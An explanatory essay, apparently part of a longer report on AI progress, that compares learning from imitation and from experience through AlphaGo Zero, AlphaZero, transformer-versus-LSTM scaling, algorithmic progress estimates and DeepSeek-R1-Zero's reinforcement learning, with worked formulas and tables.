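Go allows a more direct comparison of imitation and experience than Atari does. DeepMind first built AlphaGo, a champion program that started by learning from human games. Within two years, DeepMind built a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules at the start.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. The first move can go in any of 361 places, and a game can last 250 to 300 moves, so no computer can search every possible game. Chess programs coped with a similar problem by using hand-written rules to judge positions. *Learning to Play* recounts that nobody found rules that worked well enough for Go, so programs had to learn how to judge positions instead.

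### Starting from human games and starting from nothing

AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow its search. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on human games from an online Go server and then on games it played against itself. It played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, according to Google DeepMind (2026). In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

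AlphaGo therefore already combined imitation with experience. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), left out the imitation. It began with random weights, so its first games were random. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the older program used 48.

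The DeepMind team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This human-trained network was much stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting what professionals would play. But the self-taught network became the better player within the first 24 hours of training, and after 36 hours it had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. A network that predicts a professional perfectly will also predict the professional's mistakes, so beyond some level, predicting professionals better is no longer the same as playing better.

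Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise. The 24-hour comparison supports this for a network that only imitates human players, but it does not show whether starting from human games limits a program that then trains through self-play, as AlphaGo did.

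### The self-play loop

In December 2017 DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, a more general program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its training, which repeats these steps:

1. The network receives a position and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a prediction of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
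2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.
3. The share of simulations that passed through each possible first move gives a new list of probabilities, **π**. The program chooses its move from this list.
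4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. The training program adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and **p** moves closer to **π**. The adjusted network then plays more games.

The method in step 2 is called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score:

**score = Q + k × p × √N ÷ (1 + n)**

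Q is the average value of the move so far, p is the network's probability for it, and n is the number of simulations that have already tried it. N is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. A promising move that has rarely been tried gets a high score, but trying it repeatedly shrinks the second term until the score depends mainly on Q.

The training program adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

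**loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²**

The first term measures the error in the predicted result, and the second measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. The third discourages very large weights. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search spends 120, 600 and 80 of its 800 simulations on them. **π** is then 15%, 75% and 10%. The second term is 1.17 and would fall to its minimum of 0.73 if the network predicted those shares exactly. If v is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term is 0.64.

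Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, explains why this makes the program stronger in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*. The network learns to give immediately the answer that previously took a long search. The next search starts from that better first guess and finds an even better answer. This method is called expert iteration, and the search is the expert.

The loop also extracts a lot of information from each game. AlphaZero gets a corrected set of probabilities at every move, even in games it lost, whereas a learner that only knew who had won would have to work out which of its moves deserved the credit.

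The search is not guaranteed to find better moves than the network alone. If v, the network's estimate of who will win, is badly wrong, the search spreads the errors to earlier positions and can recommend worse moves. Early in training, the priority is therefore to learn v from finished games. This is easiest near the end of a game, when the winner is nearly obvious, and the search gradually carries that knowledge back to earlier positions.

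AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, which a new network replaced only if it won 55% of their test games. AlphaZero instead updated a single network continuously. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected in eight ways and remain equivalent. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry because chess and shogi lack it. DeepMind used almost identical settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

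### What AlphaZero achieved in three games

Elo ratings are the usual measure of players' strength in these games. A player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The last row of the table uses this formula to calculate rating gaps from the results that Silver and colleagues give for matches of 100 games.

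| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to pass an existing champion program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version) |
| Match opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
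| Implied lead in Elo points | 100 | 400 | 70 |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. In chess, AlphaZero played about 1,360 games a second during training. A single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to play all the chess training games.

DeepMind's later version of the paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, gives some different figures. Training for Go took 13 days, and AlphaZero took 30 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The chess match was also longer and fairer. In the preprint's match, thinking time was fixed at one minute per move, so a program could not spend longer on difficult positions. In the *Science* match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost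 6 and drew the rest, which implies a lead of only about 50 Elo points.

*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero at Go, but AlphaZero's opponent was the version trained for three days. The match did not include a larger AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had trained for 40 days, over 29 million games.

AlphaZero's lead over hand-designed programs was much smaller in chess than in shogi. Chess programs had been better than any human for two decades, while shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions. Within chess, AlphaZero was a bigger advance over earlier learning programs than over the best existing program. Of the earlier learning programs that Silver and colleagues list, Meep won 13 of 15 games against international masters, and Giraffe played at about the same level. Both learned by self-play, but they used hand-designed inputs and a conventional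 chess search. Self-play programs had thus been improving at chess for years while remaining much weaker than the best chess programs.

### How far ahead of the calendar AlphaGo was

*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote just before the match with Lee Sedol, compared AlphaGo with the earlier history of computer Go. Press reports had said that the win over Fan Hui came a decade early. This idea came partly from Rémi Coulom, who had designed Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs. Brundage found no careful survey to support it. A year earlier, Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on poker programs, had told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

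Extrapolating from past progress had given better forecasts than the pessimists did. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the ranks of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was only about a year too early. Progress then slowed, so extending the trend again in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. But progress had sped up again just before AlphaGo appeared. Facebook's program darkforest had risen two or three ranks in a few months after its designers combined a neural network with search, and a version of Zen had briefly reached a high amateur rank, reportedly because of the same change. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

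Even that lead depended heavily on hardware. The largest version described in DeepMind's first paper used 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program on record. The smallest, with one graphics chip and 48 processors, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding hardware to the same program raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

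Part of AlphaGo's jump therefore came from a rich company taking up a problem that small teams had been working on with modest equipment. Brundage also points to the 15 to 20 people on the project, several of them experts in computer Go. There was an overhang in the sense that the chips existed but hardly anyone had been using them for Go.

Over a longer period, the progress looks slow. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that programs had passed the level of a human beginner by 1987 but did not surpass the best player until 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years. The end date is partly inferred, because AlphaGo played only three games when it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, too few to prove that it was stronger. In October, AlphaGo Zero beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that AlphaGo Zero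 would beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the May version could win even 11% of its games against him.

Forty-six years passed between Alan Turing's 1951 chess program, which he worked out on paper, and the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the largest jump in the best chess program ratings between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress at the previous rate. Part of that jump seems to have come from faster computers in the test. The ratings come from a Swedish association that tests programs on standard hardware. They don't include AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released, so we can't use this finding to judge whether AlphaZero was a jump.

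### How much of the gain came from dropping human games

Comparing versions of AlphaGo separates the effect of dropping human games from the effect of other changes. AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, used the same kind of network, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but it started training on human games and kept some hand-designed features. The ratings below come from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

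| Version | Date | Began with human games | Elo rating | Points gained per month since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui match) | October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo (Lee Sedol match) | March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | Yes | 4,858 | 80 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | No | 5,185 | 65 |

Judged by the trend in earlier versions' ratings, training without human games caused no discontinuity. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo Master was already 1,119 points stronger than that version. Extending the trend between those two earlier versions to October 2017 gives a rating of about 5,260, slightly above AlphaGo Zero's. An early form of AlphaGo Master was beating professionals online by January 2017, and using that date would put AlphaGo Zero further below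 the trend.

Two earlier versions give only a weak basis for a trend, and that trend was already very steep. But much of AlphaGo Zero's improvement clearly came from changes other than the switch from imitation to self-play. In the team's tests, adopting the residual design that had won the 2015 ImageNet contest added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A program that starts by imitating people can use both changes.

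The 100–0 result is still good evidence that human data was unnecessary in Go, but much weaker evidence that dropping the data produced the leap in strength. For language models, the comparable question is whether practice without any pretraining would work better than practice after pretraining. AlphaGo Master suggests that starting from human data can reduce final strength only slightly.

### The human range in a day

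Progress looks most abrupt within a single training run. On the curve for the three-day AlphaGo Zero run, the rating rises from about 2,400 at hour 15, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player, to about 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best human. Steven Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an analogy for a future AI that would go from skilled to superhuman with little further work.

The curve makes strength appear to rise faster with extra compute than it really does. Developers usually make the training adjustments smaller as a run goes on, which strengthens the program, and the program at hour 15 had not yet received those gains. They also chose the network's size for the full run, and a smaller network learns faster at first. A team with only 15 hours would have used a different network and a shorter schedule, and would probably have produced a program rated above 2,400. The larger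 network in the 40-day run seems to have needed more compute to reach either rating.

A fairer question is how strong a program can be at each level of compute if its developers plan for that level from the start.

### Strength rises smoothly with compute

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. (Andy Jones also wrote about an overhang after GPT-3.) Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero programs with networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and had them play each other. He also tested the best against a program that plays these boards perfectly. He then took the strongest program for each amount of training compute.

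On every board, these best programs followed the same pattern. Below a certain amount of compute, they played no better than at random. Above it, their rating rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until they reached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed to start improving by four and the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

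Jones had wondered whether a little more compute would ever suddenly make a program much stronger, which might mean that the program had discovered some key insight. He found no such spikes, although he cautions that this could be a property of Hex and its simple rules.

AlphaGo Zero gained 1,600 points between hours 15 and 40, while its total compute grew only 2.7 times. That is about 3,750 points for each tenfold increase in compute, more than seven times the slope in Hex. Some of the difference may come from the games themselves, but Jones's individual training runs in Hex also follow an S-shaped curve. A run that starts out weaker than the best programs at the same compute and later matches them must rise more steeply than they do, so a single run will always make the middle of the human range look narrower than it is.

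*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a similar relationship for AlphaZero programs that played Connect Four and Pentago. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extended it to two single-player video games with a different learning method. The study ranked programs by comparing their scores on the same levels, and found gains of 241 and 224 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. The fitted trend held with up to a hundred times more compute.

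Elo ratings were much more predictable than average game scores, because a program can improve steadily for a long time and then gain many points at once when it first completes a valuable task. Zheng and colleagues also found a stretch in one game where the best network size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

Capability can jump within a short time even if it rises smoothly with compute. If a company multiplied its training compute for a Hex program by 1,000 in one month, Jones's slope would predict a gain of 1,500 points, enough to win practically every game against the old version. The jump would come from the rapid increase in compute, as in the argument from overhang. Google could do something like this for board games because it already had thousands of TPUs. First-generation TPUs were designed to run trained networks,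 which also takes up most of the computation in self-play.

Such a large increase in chips is hard to repeat, because a company that already uses 5,000 at once cannot easily find a thousand times as many for the next attempt. Improvement in Hex is also limited, because no player can do better than perfect play.

### Why the loop worked in board games

AlphaZero was given the exact rules of the game, which Silver and colleagues describe as its only starting knowledge. That is a great deal of knowledge, because the rules let the program work out which position follows from any move. Its search could therefore look ahead without ever being wrong about how the game works. DQN had no such model of Atari games and could learn what a move did only by trying it.

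Self-play games were also quick to play, and losing one did no harm. Each move in chess took 40 milliseconds, including the 800 simulations. Playing 44 million games against real opponents at human speed would have been infeasible.

Finally, every game produced a clear result. DQN had failed at Montezuma's Revenge because random play almost never earned a point. In Go, one of two random players always wins, so the program could learn even from its first games. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that 50,000 random games on a small board are enough to train a fairly good value network, and that this knowledge transfers well to the full board. The program's opponent improved along with it, which kept the games close enough to be informative.

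Formal mathematics, the subject of DeepMind's AlphaProof, has exact rules and an automatic check, as board games do, but a random attempt at a proof almost always fails. Most paid work has neither exact rules nor a quick and certain result, so the board-game results are weak evidence of how fast the same loop would run there.

### What it costs today

The first superhuman programs needed the resources of a very large company, but later ones needed less. According to Jang, KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, had cut the compute needed to train a strong program from scratch by a factor of 40 by 2020. Over about three years, that is a reduction of roughly 3.4 times a year, similar to the threefold yearly reduction that Epoch AI estimates for pretraining.

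Jang estimated that building a strong Go program in 2026 would cost a few thousand dollars in rented compute, whereas DeepMind had needed a research team and millions of dollars. He partly credits language models that write code. Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the public page for his program, that his best network wins 77% of its games against a recent release of KataGo. He had Claude run most of the experiments on a small group of workstation graphics chips. By a preliminary count, training took about 3,000 chip-hours, compared with an estimated 464,000 for AlphaGo Zero, although the newer chips are also much faster.

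The comparison overstates the new program's advantage, because Jang's total does not come from a run that started with only the rules. He advises anyone repeating the project to begin with games by human experts or an existing Go program, check that the network has learned to evaluate positions, and only then add search and self-play. Nine years after AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary, starting with imitation still took fewer resources.

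## The transformer in 2017: an advantage that grows with scale

In 2017, while DeepMind was removing human games from its Go programs, a team at Google introduced the transformer, a new kind of neural network for translation. It still learned by imitation, from millions of sentences that people had translated. But it soon replaced older networks in language models, and its advantage over those networks seems to grow with training compute. When a method's advantage grows this way, the size of the jump it causes depends on how much compute developers have when they adopt it.

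### How a transformer processes text

Most earlier language programs used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The standard type was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), designed to keep information over many steps. Each update needs the result of the previous one, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row, no matter how many chips are available. Information about the first word also has to survive hundreds of updates to affect how the network handles the last word.

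A transformer compares words with each other directly, through a calculation called attention. For each word, the network produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get a score for each pair, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V**

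Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns scores into weights. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb "are" agrees with "keys". If we consider only three of the other words, and "are" has a score of 2 with "keys", 1 with "cabinet" and 0 with "old" after the division by √d, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's new description of "are" then draws mostly on "keys", and it would do so just as easily if 500 words separated them.

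A transformer doesn't have to process words one after another, so it can process every position of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips well. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs of words it has to compare. This hardly matters for ordinary sentences, for which attention usually takes less computation than a recurrent layer.

Earlier translation programs had already added attention to recurrent networks. The Google team's main step was to drop the recurrent part.

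### The translation results

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tested two sizes of transformer on standard translation tasks. BLEU, the usual score, measures how much a program's wording overlaps with a human translation, on a scale up to 100. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, which takes much more compute and usually raises the score a little. The table gives training compute in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

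| System | English–German BLEU | Compute | English–French BLEU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single system | 26.0 | 20 | 40.6 | 120 |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 77 | 41.3 | 1,200 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The scores alone don't look like a jump. In German, the large transformer was 2.4 points ahead of the best single system, but the four earlier single systems in the comparison were spread over 2.3 points and had all come out within the previous year. So the lead equaled at most about a year of recent progress. In French, the large transformer led the best single system by 1.2 points and the best ensemble by half a point.

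The savings in compute were more impressive. The small transformer beat the best earlier single system on German with a sixth of the compute, and the large one beat the best earlier ensemble on French with about a fiftieth. With compute requirements falling threefold a year, those savings equal 1.6 and 3.6 years of progress. The second figure overstates the advantage, because ensembles use a lot of extra compute to gain a fraction of a point. On French, the small transformer did worse than every earlier system.

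### The gap between transformers and LSTMs

Translating single sentences gives a network little chance to use distant words. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. The comparison was between networks of similar size rather than similar training compute, so it is better evidence of where the transformer's advantage comes from than of how much compute it saves.

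Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the savings directly. They trained a range of small LSTMs and transformers, none with more than 29 million weights, and recorded each network's loss, which for a language model is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. The team set the lowest possible loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the remainder, L, for the best networks at each amount of compute, C:

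**Transformer: L = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)**

**LSTM: L = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)**

The transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows. We can measure this advantage by calculating how much compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer.

- **At 10¹⁵ operations**, the transformer's L is 3.47. Setting the LSTM formula equal to 3.47 gives C = 6.2 × 10¹⁵, so the LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute.
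- **At 10¹⁸ operations**, the transformer's L is 1.83. An LSTM reaches that level at 9.1 × 10¹⁹, which is about 91 times as much.

A thousandfold increase in compute has made the gap 15 times wider. The gap grows in proportion to C^0.39 (the exponent is 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. These results are approximate because the published exponents are rounded. Gundlach and colleagues themselves report a gap of 7.9 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one, and they extrapolate to about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017.

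Estimates of very large gaps are much less certain than estimates of small ones, because they rest on curves fitted to tiny networks. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage in these tests, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### Why the same method can cause a slow rise or a sudden one

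The largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes nearly five years. If developers adopt the transformer at 10¹⁵ operations and still have to build the compute for larger runs, it reduces the compute they need sixfold at first and 91-fold by the end of those five years. An observer would see fast, steady progress. This is roughly what happened after 2017, and Scott Alexander has remarked that the years from the transformer to ChatGPT went mostly into scaling.

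Now suppose that nobody thinks of the transformer until developers are already training LSTMs with 10¹⁸ operations. They can switch in a single training run and get the 91-fold saving at once. Against a trend of threefold a year, that is a discontinuity of 4.1 years, compared with 1.7 years for the early discovery. The same invention causes a bigger jump when it comes late because developers already have enough compute for its advantage to be large.

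Real developers might not be able to use that compute so quickly. The large transformer of 2017 trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, while DeepMind, which had the same parent company as the transformer's developers, used thousands of chips for AlphaZero that year. Some additional hardware was therefore available, but larger training runs also needed new techniques. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest that later changes to the transformer may have helped mainly by making more compute usable. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and connections between chips become too slow.

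Developers also have to notice the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important innovation may look modest, and some might even look harmful, in small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the advantage gets harder to miss as experiments grow. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of that year's experiments. This puts some limit on how large an undiscovered advantage can become, provided that researchers try the alternatives at scale, which most vision researchers had not done before AlexNet.

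Reinforcement learning may also work better at scale, since it has to start with a model that already succeeds sometimes. Forethought thinks scale probably does help but calls the evidence inconclusive. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits much of reinforcement learning's recent success to the better data used to pretrain today's models.

### How much later progress came from the transformer

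The threefold yearly fall in compute requirements is the baseline for judging jumps in this field, but researchers disagree about what it measures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year, or around 22,000-fold over the period. Its main statistical model assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate over time, whatever the amount of compute, although versions that let the scaling exponents vary fitted the data nearly as well.

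Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions, by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring the effect. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together saved only 7.9 times the compute. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023 gave a much larger total of 3,360, made up as follows:

| Change | Saving in compute by 2023 |
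|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |

The second row shows the effect of correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra compute on larger models. A 2022 study found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total, and both grow with compute.

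If this is right, much of what looked like a stream of new inventions was a single invention whose advantage grew with compute. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up. If the gap between transformers and LSTMs widens tenfold by 2025, the method of Ho and colleagues would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms did not change.

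Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. He counts better data, longer texts and more efficient use of chips separately. As a check, he considers nanochat, a recent program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient code and 8-fold from better data. He more or less admits that these figures are guesses that happen to fit the total.

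One commenter on the post objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six of more than 40 innovations. The untested ones included a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights), which the commenter thought gave about a twofold gain by itself, and several features of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. A member of the team replied that the paper was meant to explain progress only up to 2023, and that most of these innovations came later. The objection still applies to claims about progress today. Byrnes raised his own estimate to tenfold, from between three- and fivefold, after hearing from commenters.

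Some of the omitted or simplified innovations may also depend on scale. Mixture-of-experts designs use only part of a large network for each token, and the paper credits them with a fixed twofold saving. Forethought cites two other studies that found savings of 7 and 20 times that grew with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale.

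In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the disputed estimate, accepts much of the criticism. He agrees that earlier work mostly overlooked better data and gains that depend on scale, but he objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from small experiments. Gundlach's team found that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the 3,360-fold total to anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. That range includes the original 22,000, so the experiments don't establish how large the total gain was. They provide better evidence that the gain came mainly from a few changes.

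Experiments by Patel and Han support the emphasis on data. They trained models with each year's public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the result leaves out the switch to the transformer, the largest item in Gundlach's account. They also warn that careful data selection may help small models like theirs more than large ones.

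The answer also matters to Byrnes because he expects a future type of AI to replace language models. He thinks researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt a new method. If so, most of the method's advantage would arrive at once instead of over many years of refinement. He reads the history of the transformer as weak support for this view.

The dispute also changes how large any future jump would look. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would equal 2.1 years of progress if efficiency triples each year, but nearly nine years at Byrnes's rate of 30% a year. His figure excludes better data, however, and reinforcement learning produces its own data, so a rate that includes data is a fairer comparison. Patel and Han measured a 1.57-fold yearly gain from data and design together, which would put the same improvement about five years ahead of the trend.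 Ho's rough guess, which also includes training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, which would put it only one year ahead.

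## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but R1-Zero is the one whose training is publicly documented. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, skipping the usual intermediate stage in which the model imitates worked solutions. (R1, the version for ordinary users, includes that stage.) R1-Zero began reinforcement learning with everything it had learned from imitating text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing.

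### One training step

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion weights that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes a training step that works like this:

1. The training program picks 32 questions in mathematics, coding, science or logic. A template asks the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, or 512 rollouts in all.
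3. A checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. A separate reward encourages the right format, but nothing grades the reasoning itself.
4. The program scores each attempt against the average of its group of 16.
5. It adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The scoring method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, its score, or advantage, is:

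**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Leaving aside the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. On a harder question with a single correct attempt, that attempt scores +3.87 and the others −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

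The program then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

**average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ) − β × drift**

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping limits ρᵢ to a set range, so one lucky attempt cannot change the model too much in a single update. The last term is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with a newer copy every 400 steps. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

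GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, even if the attempt went wrong only near the end, so its feedback is cruder than the move-by-move corrections AlphaZero got from its search. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search too, but text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and the team struggled to train a good enough value network. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but it was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct.

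### What the training changed

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. (A survey of attempts to reproduce the work, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists an earlier figure of 71.0%.)

The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look bigger than it was, because a model that has only been pretrained is poor at answering questions of any kind. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison, since DeepSeek built it from the same pretrained model with more conventional methods, including imitation of good answers.

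| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |

The gains were largest where the model had been trained on questions with short, checkable answers. On real software problems, R1-Zero did hardly any better than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's explanation is that it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because testing a repair to a large program takes a long time and slows down training. R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning.

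R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first, then spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek describes an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its work.

At least one abrupt change has a more ordinary explanation. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the score and the average length jumped. Use of the word "wait" spiked at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to that too. Some of the extra length may have been unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a version of GRPO that removes a bias in the original and uses tokens more efficiently.

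The run took 512 graphics chips a little over eight days, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, close to the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the model would have written 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number it had read in pretraining. This was very little practice compared with the imitation before it, but it was enough for R1-Zero to score twice as high in the competition as the conventionally trained model.

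### How imitation becomes an overhang

Practice could improve the pretrained model so much because the model already succeeded some of the time. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If the success rate had been one in a million, R1-Zero's entire training run would have produced about five correct answers.

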